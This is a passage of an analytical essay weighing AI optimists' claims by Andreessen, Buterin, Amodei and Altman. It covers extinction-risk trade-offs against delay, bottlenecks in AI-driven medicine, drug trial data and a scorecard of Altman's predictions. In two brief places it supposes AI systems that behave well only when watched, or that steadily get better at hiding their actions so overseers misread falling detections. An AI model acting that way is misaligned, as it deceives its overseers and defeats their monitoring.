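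That is the right place to draw the line, because past technologies were tools that didn't choose how they were used. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it.

Andreessen's best reply is that markets already keep technology in line with what people want. Customers won't pay for an AI that ignores them, so companies compete to build obedient ones. He took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, who expects people to lose control of that machine and welcomes it. Andreessen insists that it "works for us". Competition removes faults that customers notice, but it does much less about an AI that behaves well only when someone is checking.

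### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to the manifesto in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023). According to the Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism*, he thought that technology is often great for humanity but that AI could be an exception. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as software that is harder to hack and cleaner indoor air to stop disease from spreading, rather than have governments take control of AI to protect everyone from it. He called this approach "d/acc", for defensive acceleration. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how it brought together ideas that people usually treat as opposed.

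Buterin has explained the idea with geography. On the open steppe, where attack is easy, people must conquer or be conquered. Mountains and seas protect the people behind them, who can then live freely and trade. He wants technology to make defense easier in the same way.

Andreessen had already called for AI in cyberdefence and biological defence, so he and Buterin agree on a good deal, but they differ over whether anyone needs to favour defence deliberately. Andreessen could object that nobody can speed up defence without also speeding up attack, because an AI that finds a security hole for the owner of a system can find the same hole for a thief. This is a real problem for AI models, though not for defences such as air filters. Buterin also drew hope from problems such as smog and the ozone hole, which one generation of technology caused and the next helped to fix. But that pattern requires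 people to survive the first generation, so it offers little reassurance if the first serious failure of a superintelligence kills everyone.

### What delay costs

The manifesto's most striking claim is that any slowing of AI will cost lives. Delay can cost lives. The RTS,S malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials while malaria killed hundreds of thousands of people a year.

But Andreessen counted only the deaths that AI would prevent. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Even if AI could stop all of those deaths immediately, delaying it by a year would result in 62 million deaths. If the same delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people alive. Andreessen can ignore the lives a delay might save only if the risk of extinction is practically zero, so his argument depends on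 his claim that "AI doesn't want".

Jones worked out how much risk would be worth taking. Economists use a utility function to describe how much wellbeing people get from their consumption. The more curved the function is, the less an extra dollar adds to a rich person's wellbeing. Jones measured the curvature with γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so wellbeing has an upper limit.

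In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

Jones valued a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption. Multiplying six by the 1% yearly risk of extinction gives 6%, which is below the 10% growth rate, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer they have more to lose, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times consumption. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the product starts at 12%, and society shouldn't use the AI at all.

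Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. His second model doesn't need them, because it calculates what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting. In that model, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
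| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies only about a 7% risk, because the wellbeing people get from wealth soon approaches a ceiling. Longer lives change the result because they aren't subject to that ceiling. A second century of life adds another hundred years of wellbeing, which can be weighed directly against the chance of losing the first. So Andreessen's case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth.

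Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether longer lives are included. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with γ at 2) fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. With longer lives included, it rose from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. The 91% comes almost entirely from the discount rates he chose. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of up to 50%.

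All these figures compare using AI now with never using it. Jones acknowledged that it might be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) focused on whether to wait, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it would then raise life expectancy if the chance of extinction, x, satisfied (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x were below 97%. If superintelligence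 added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds that waiting is often better than launching at once. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, it is a little over nine years. When safety work achieves almost nothing, waiting is pointless even if the risk starts at 80%. Bostrom advised moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warned that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

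However, Bostrom's basic model overstates the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he gave everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day implies a real figure of about 0.76%, which is lower because much of the world's population is young. With a death rate close to the real one, his formula gives a best delay of about ten years in the 20% case, instead of eight months.

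Bostrom also counted only living people, and said that a full answer would have to consider more. In 2003 he had shown that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. People could accept all his figures and still disagree about what to do, depending on whether they care more about their ageing parents or the next million years.

### Andreessen in 2026

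Andreessen hasn't retreated from his main claims. His firm reissued a 2023 discussion of the manifesto on 1 January 2026. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (May 2026), he and Rogan discussed his view that AI will be overwhelmingly positive in the long run and should mainly add to people's abilities instead of replacing them.

Andreessen has, however, argued that change will be slower than many people expect. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (April 2026), he said that AI utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because the world is messy and has eight billion people in it. In *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, June 2026), he thought that the largest effects were still to come and that many of the biggest barriers to change were institutional, such as regulation.

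This weakens his argument about the harm of delay. If institutions will hold up new treatments for years anyway, getting the AI a year sooner may save few of the 62 million people who die in that year. Andreessen would say governments should remove the barriers. But then much of the life-saving work is reforming hospitals and drug regulators, which a country could do while AI companies took longer over safety.

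## Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and the claim of a century of medicine in a decade

Much of Andreessen's case rests on medicine, and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" describes in far more detail what AI might do there. Amodei predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He had worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, but he warned that any of his predictions could easily be wrong and hoped that a group of experts would write a better version.

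### What more intelligence buys

Taking powerful AI as given, Amodei asked what it would achieve in each field. Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output that one more worker or machine brings. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wanted people to think about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what gets in the way once there is plenty of intelligence. He listed five limits:

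- The physical world is slow. Cells take time to grow, and scientists often can't plan an experiment until they have the result of the last one.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. Small errors grow so fast in them that even a vastly better computer can see only slightly further ahead.
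- People have laws, habits and fears. Amodei thought that regulation or misplaced fear had held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

He expected these limits to be strict at first and then to loosen, except for the laws of physics. An AI can't make a mouse age faster, but it might invent a test on cells that replaces the mouse. This is a sensible way to think about the problem, but he doesn't say how long the early period will last, and the whole forecast depends on that.

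### The argument about biology

Many biologists doubted that AI would change much, because better analysis can't rescue poor data. Amodei replied that he meant a "virtual biologist" rather than software for analysing data. It would do nearly everything biologists do, including choosing experiments, telling people or robots how to run them, and inventing new methods.

He then argued that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thought they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Five to ten years with powerful AI would then bring as many major discoveries as 50 to 100 years without it, and he expected the rest of medicine mostly to follow.

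Amodei believed that talent was the main shortage, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money wasn't the main obstacle. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, many AIs could work on them at the same time.

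This evidence is suggestive, but there are other explanations. A scientist who makes one big discovery gets a better laboratory and better students, which help with the next one. A lack of data, as well as of imagination, delayed CRISPR, because biologists couldn't tell that bacteria use it against viruses until they had enough viral DNA to compare. Amodei also mentioned promising work, such as the research behind mRNA vaccines, where somebody already had the idea but other scientists refused to support it for years.

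If big discoveries account for half of progress and become ten times as frequent while the other half continues at its current rate, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, near the bottom of Amodei's range. Reaching a full century would require routine work to speed up as well.

Amodei was very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because too many things would have to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments. Yet he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast. The two views are consistent if the limit is a fixed delay. Suppose every line of research needs at least four years of consecutive experiments. None could then finish in one year, but a thousand might finish together after four.

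Amodei expected medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic ones and prevent Alzheimer's. He thought cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more. In support, he noted that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 87% in a century and take nearly 150 years to fall by 95%, so his forecast goes somewhat beyond a century of the current trend.

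Amodei also predicted that the human lifespan would double to about 150 years, reasoning that life expectancy had nearly doubled in the 20th century. But he acknowledged that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing itself. He admitted in a footnote that nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment had done this.

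### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that nobody can shorten a fraction f of the time a project takes, and that AI makes everything else s times faster. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Amdahl's law, from computer science, says that if a fraction f of the time a process takes can't be shortened, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/f, however fast the rest becomes. If a tenth of the time medical research takes can't be shortened, no amount of intelligence can make it more than ten times faster.

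| Share of time nobody can shorten | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Even when only 5% of the time is fixed, AI has to do everything else 19 times faster to reach a tenfold gain.

Most of the time it takes to develop a new drug could be time that AI can't shorten. Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts laboratory and animal work at four to seven years and human trials at about ten and a half years on average. If AI did all the laboratory and animal work instantly but didn't shorten the trials, a drug would arrive only 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast.

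Amodei thought that a drug that works really well could get through trials in about a year. If AI also made the laboratory work ten times faster, total development time would fall from 14.5–17.5 years to 1.4–1.7, about a tenfold gain. If trials took five years instead, the gain would be only about threefold. So for a single drug, the tenfold speedup implied by a century of medicine in a decade depends mainly on how long trials take.

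However, Amdahl's law only gives the time each drug takes, and AI could also increase the number of drugs. If AI came up with ten times as many good drugs, and there were enough money and volunteers to test them all, ten times as many would reach patients each year once the first ones finished trials. Slow trials would then delay the compressed century but not prevent it. But researchers also learn from how patients respond. If a cure takes five rounds of trials, each based on the results of the last, it would take five years with one-year trials and 25 with five-year trials. Amodei assumed that "a few tries" would be enough.

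The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, modeled Amodei's question. He treated research as a large set of tasks and progress as an average of how well people or machines do them. With an ordinary average, brilliant work on some tasks makes up for slow work on others, but with a harmonic mean, the average in Amdahl's law, the slow tasks dominate. He cited estimates from hundreds of fields suggesting that the typical field is close to the harmonic mean.

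In his main example, a third of research spending goes to machines and other equipment and the rest to people. If AI made the machines infinitely good at what they already do, progress per dollar would rise only 2.25-fold. If AI also took over some of the tasks that people do, the limit would be fourfold at a quarter of those tasks, ninefold at half, and 225-fold at 90%. A tenfold gain therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people do, no matter how capable it is.

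The 225 is far above anything in the table because Jones measured progress per dollar. Once AI does most tasks for almost nothing, a laboratory can spend its whole budget on the rest. The extra money helps if those tasks require hiring nurses or buying microscopes, but it cannot shorten a five-year follow-up. Jones expected enormous gains in fields that are nearly all thinking, such as pure mathematics, where AI has already proved famous results. He thought drug development might speed up only modestly.

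### Missing data

Biologists mostly accept that AI will help them, but many think Amodei underestimated how much they still don't know. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, called the vision inspiring but thought Amodei mostly passed over the tools it would require. Nobody can reliably predict whether a gene moved from a plant into a bacterium will make a working protein. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. McCarty wanted faster experiments and better measurements first, because AI models need both to learn how a cell works.

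In 2021 AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave biologists in one day what they had spent decades working out by hand. This seems to be a counterexample, but AlphaFold learned from a huge, clean database of shapes that people had already measured. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* points out that no such database exists for cancer, which is really more than 200 diseases. Researchers have to kill a tumour cell to see what is inside it, so they can't watch it evolve.

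David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said on a podcast that predicting protein structure is perhaps a thousandth of the kind of problem his industry faces (Angelo, 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI*). He also thought general chatbots were "not particularly good" at biology and expected more from specialised models.

Amodei replies that a virtual biologist would collect the missing data. This answers the objection that AI can only analyse the data people give it. But it also means that AI can learn no faster than somebody can run the experiments, so slow laboratory work is still a problem.

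Robots could speed up laboratory work, but so far they can do only part of it. According to Transformer, they already run some experiments on hundreds of tissue samples in parallel. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, says they still struggle with biology research, which takes constant small adjustments and human dexterity. McCarty quotes a laboratory head, Sam Rodriques, whose team took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To catch this, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. A superintelligence might solve this by designing better robots, but somebody would still have to build them.

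### Why trials take so long

Amodei blamed much of the slowness of trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so researchers need a lot of patients to detect the benefit. He is right that large effects are much easier to prove. In a typical cancer trial, researchers wait until enough patients have died to compare death rates with and without the drug. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the usual formula gives about 630 deaths if the drug lowers the death rate by a fifth, and about 65 if it halves it.

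Amodei's main example was the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But these vaccines could be tested faster than treatments for most diseases, because the virus was spreading so fast that thousands of volunteers were exposed to it within months and researchers could soon count who fell ill.

In a later interview Amodei again suggested that trials might take a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of older women. Tests in rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, so about 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Companies have still largely given up on the field, which should be an easy one by Amodei's reasoning,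 and only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, researchers have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

This is the best objection to the essay because it shows what happens when companies can already pick good drugs. Even a perfect drug wouldn't shorten the trial much, since researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures among the people who didn't get it.

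Amodei's answer is to measure something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find similar early signs for other diseases. Teslo agrees this would help, but notes that it took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a measure. The science was good enough, but the data was scattered among companies and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators should decide now what evidence they would need before accepting such measures, or before accepting AI simulations in place of some tests.

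The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) reasonably proposes that regulators should insist on a randomised trial when only a trial can answer the question, and otherwise accept other good evidence. It adds that developers should test any model used for approval against real patients' outcomes, not only against other models.

Economists raise a different problem: good ideas don't spread by themselves. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has already added many researchers, and predicts that ideas from AI will meet the same barriers as ideas from people. Marcus, in *F cancer*, quotes Emilia Javorsky on new antibiotics, which make little money, however good the chemistry, because doctors have to use them sparingly to stop bacteria becoming resistant.

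Amodei replied that medicine has an unusually good record here, because people generally use a drug once it exists. That is true of most drugs that reach the market, but it applies less to drugs that no company finds worth developing, such as new antibiotics, or to treatments that people distrust.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

The evidence so far can't refute Amodei's prediction of a compressed century, because the decade he describes starts only when powerful AI arrives. In June 2026 he still thought powerful AI was a year or two away if current trends continued. But the evidence does bear on his assumptions about clinical trials.

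A promising molecule proposed by an AI is a discovery, but it is not yet a treatment. A company still has to test it in the laboratory and in animals before anyone can give it to people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* sets out the stages that follow. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. A regulator then decides whether to approve it. According to Teslo, about nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail.

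As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, and at least two such drugs had failed in early trials. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. AJMC (2025) reported that in phase 3 trials, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA should decide early in 2027. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with ordinary physics simulations.

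Rentosertib is a purer test because its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In an early phase 2 trial with 71 patients, it improved lung function by 98.4 millilitres, according to Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. That would be impressive if it holds up, since the approved drugs only slow the disease, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial*. But 71 patients are too few to be sure the drug works, and the phase 3 trial only began in July 2026 (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026).

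Trials as a whole haven't become faster. The typical drug approved in 2024 took 9.3 years to get from its first human trial to approval, according to IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025. A study reported by AJMC (2026) followed drugs approved from 2014 to 2024 until insurers or health systems agreed to pay for them. The median time in the United States was 9.3 years, and across the four countries studied the wait stayed the same or got longer over the decade.

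Better organisation could remove some of this time. IQVIA found that drugs typically spent 17 months waiting between trials. Eliminating that wait would cut 9.3 years to about 7.9, a useful gain but still far from one year. IQVIA also found that a few drugs approved between 2020 and 2024 got through the process years faster than similar ones, so the average isn't a fixed limit.

AI's measured effect on trials is still small. Researchers at Tufts University tried an AI agent on a cancer drug programme and estimated that it saved about ten weeks, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). That is about 2% of a ten-year programme. The number of drugs in development has not jumped either. The data firm Citeline counted 22,940 at the start of 2026, about 4% fewer than a year before, according to BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades*. Citeline cautioned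 that a change in its counting method may have contributed to the drop, and that the true number had probably been fairly flat for a few years.

The history of drug failures helps explain why better chemistry isn't enough. In the 1990s, 30–40% of failures happened because the molecule itself had poor properties, such as not dissolving well. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence* reports that this has fallen to 10–15%, while failures because the drug didn't treat the disease haven't improved, since biologists haven't become much better at choosing what a drug should target. AI that only designs molecules would mostly help with the chemistry problems that have already declined. Amodei's virtual biologist is supposed to help with choosing targets, and rentosertib is an early test of that because AI also chose its target.

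Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes one hopeful sign in the industry figures, a "tantalizing" benefit for programmes that use AI, even as development times grew longer overall. But companies may be choosing their best projects for AI, which would make it look more useful than it is. Most drugs now in trials were started before today's models existed, and a company can't redesign a molecule halfway through its trials, so if AI is already making drugs much better, the approval figures will take years to show it.

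In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", Transformer reports.

### Minds, poor countries, governments and work

Amodei was less sure about fields outside biology. Of these, he was most confident about mental health, because he saw neuroscience as a branch of biology and expected the same speed-up. He guessed that AI could help cure or prevent most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and could also make ordinary people calmer and happier. He admitted that he wasn't an expert in psychiatric disease. The objection about trials also applies here, since it takes a long time to find out whether someone has recovered from depression for good.

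Amodei was optimistic about getting new medicines to poor countries and guessed that perhaps half of the benefits would reach even the poorest within 5 to 10 years. He was less confident about their economies, where corruption and weak institutions matter as much as good ideas. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. He thought this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, at about $2,000 per person, up to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Even ten years of 20% growth would multiply an economy by about 6.2, giving roughly $12,400 per person, a little below China's $13,000 or so. If the population also grew by 2.5% a year, income per person would reach only about $9,700.

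Amodei was much less optimistic about peace and government than about medicine. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He wanted democracies to get ahead in AI, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined them. He also hoped that AI could make courts fairer and public services easier to use. He called these ideas vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian", and thought the triumph of democracy was "perhaps not even likely".

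Amodei found the future of work the hardest question to answer. In the short run he expected people to keep their jobs, because if AI does 90% of a job, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and get much more done. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who spends less time on routine scans and more on difficult diagnoses. Andreessen applied the same kind of reasoning to the long run, but Amodei expected AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage would no longer protect people's jobs. He thought a universal basic income might be a small part of the solution, and said he had kept the chapter short because he lacked clear answers.

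## Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" and its dated predictions

Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", which he published on his personal blog in June 2025, gives dates for its predictions, whereas Amodei left open when powerful AI would arrive. Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and hoped that humanity would pass "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. Nearly 600,000 people had read the essay by April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026).

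Altman argued that the least certain part of the scientific work is over. Intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on progress, and he expected both to become abundant in the 2030s. Life would change enormously but feel manageable to the people living through it, because each new wonder soon becomes routine.

The claim about science leaves out the first step in Altman's plan for the future, which is to "solve the alignment problem". Nobody has done that yet, and it may be the hardest scientific problem of all.

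### Cheap intelligence

Altman had worked out parts of the argument in two earlier essays. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, because deep learning, the method behind today's AI, kept improving predictably as companies put more resources into it. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that AI still made things up, behaved unpredictably and cost a great deal to run. Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* highlighted the essay's warning that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for the rich.

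"Three Observations" (February 2025) is mostly about money. Altman observed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a base-ten scale, each step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the one before. He also observed that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Together, these observations suggest that a company with a fixed budget could still afford about one more step a year.

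His other observation was that the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the last. If each step is also worth ten times as much, investors earn the same return every time. If the next step is worth 20 times as much, and the one after that 50 times, the return rises with each step. Altman therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gave no evidence for this observation, though OpenAI's investors need it to be true more than they need the others.

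The observation about cost has held up well. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Altman and Epoch both illustrate the trend with examples far steeper than the trend. Altman cites a 150-fold drop in price between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, but a tenfold yearly fall would have produced only about a 22-fold drop over that period. Epoch cites the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, which fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At Epoch's average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

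These figures measure the price of a fixed level of ability. They don't mean that people will spend less on AI, since buyers keep moving to better models and Altman expects lower prices to lead to much more use. In September 2025 he wanted to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. He suggested that with ten gigawatts AI might find a cure for cancer, or tutor every student on earth, and that without more computing power people would have to choose between the two. That worry is odd, because three months earlier he had described AI as nearly "too cheap to meter". Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, used the same phrase in 1954 in a prediction about electricity that did not come true.

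Altman expects the cost of AI to settle near the cost of the electricity it uses. He put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about 0.004 cents, a tenth of Epoch's latest price for a science question. The comparison is rough, because a hard question may take more computing than an average query. But it suggests that prices can't keep falling at this rate for long unless each answer also takes less energy.

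Altman gives much less reason to expect cheap energy. He has invested in Helion, a company trying to build fusion power stations. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion aimed to sell power at one cent a kilowatt-hour and was on pace to produce net energy from fusion by 2024. It did not produce net energy in 2024.

Even if intelligence and energy became nearly free, other limits would remain. Altman wrote that with both in abundance "(and good governance)" people could theoretically have anything else, so his claim also depends on governance. He left out time. The final-stage trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, is due to involve 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, and free electricity wouldn't shorten it. Altman conceded in December 2026 that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments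 are slow and data is limited.

### The scorecard

The best-known predictions come from one short passage in "The Gentle Singularity", and Altman hedged each one more than the last. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The statement about agents described something he said had already happened by June 2025, and "may" means that nothing in 2027 could strictly refute the one about robots. The 2026 prediction is therefore the only testable one in the passage, though Altman's blog has others.

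| Prediction | Made | Due | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion gets more energy out of fusion than it puts in | July 2022 | 2024 | Missed |
| Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | September 2024 | About 2030–2035 | Not yet due |
| Agents "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Partly right, mainly in software |
| A given level of AI becomes about ten times cheaper each year | February 2025 | Every year | Right, and slightly low |
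| Anyone can call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 | February 2025 | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Systems that can figure out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Right |
| Robots that can do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |

Altman made the prediction about agents in January 2025, in a post called "Reflections". Programmers did start handing work to agents that year. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). But this was most likely to happen first at an AI company. In December 2026, Altman said that some start-ups had two or three founders directing an enormous number of agents, which had not been possible at such a scale even a year earlier. So by his own account, the biggest changes came after 2025.

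Robots have welded cars for decades, so Altman must have meant robots that can do many different jobs in unfamiliar places. His vision depends on them more than the word "may" suggests, because without them people would still have to do the construction work. He imagined people building the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots would mine minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres.

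### New mathematics

The prediction about novel insights came true by a wide margin. Later in 2025, OpenAI expected its systems to make only small discoveries in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028, but the big ones came in 2026.

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up" and reach infinite speed. OpenAI's proof, which a computer has checked, shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A single agent working continuously would need about a century to do the same 880,000 hours of work.

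People disagree about what the humans contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work, and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force and which they also produced with a lot of help from AI (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, November 2026).

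If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the approach and the agents carried it out. That would be weaker evidence that AI can find a promising approach itself, though carrying out a proof this hard surely also takes plenty of ideas.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread, followed in November. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the proof seemed to show AI making scientific discoveries "on its own". That overstates the AI's independence a little, because a mathematician was working with Claude.

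These results settle Altman's prediction about novel insights. But they are much weaker support for his December 2026 claim that AI will end the common cold, because proofs are far easier to check than new drugs.

### Whether a smooth curve is gentle

Altman's argument that the change will feel gradual is partly mathematical. He wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", though it is "one smooth curve". If something doubles every year, it will be 1,024 times bigger in ten years, and ten years ago it was about a thousandth of its present size. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, so the apparent steepness ahead doesn't show that anything special is about to happen.

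But whether a change is gentle depends on how fast it comes, not just on whether its curve is "smooth". A curve that doubles every month is as smooth as one that doubles every decade, but training as a nurse or getting most laws passed takes years in either case.

Smooth progress can also produce a sudden reversal. Chess computers improved steadily for decades. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997, and no human champion has much chance against the best programs now. An AI that gets steadily better at hiding what it does could go from nearly always getting caught to nearly never, and its owners might mistake the drop in detections for an improvement.

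OpenAI's own measurements show how much can change along a curve like this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies track how well their models predict text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The model gives a probability, p, to the piece of text that actually comes next, and then:

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

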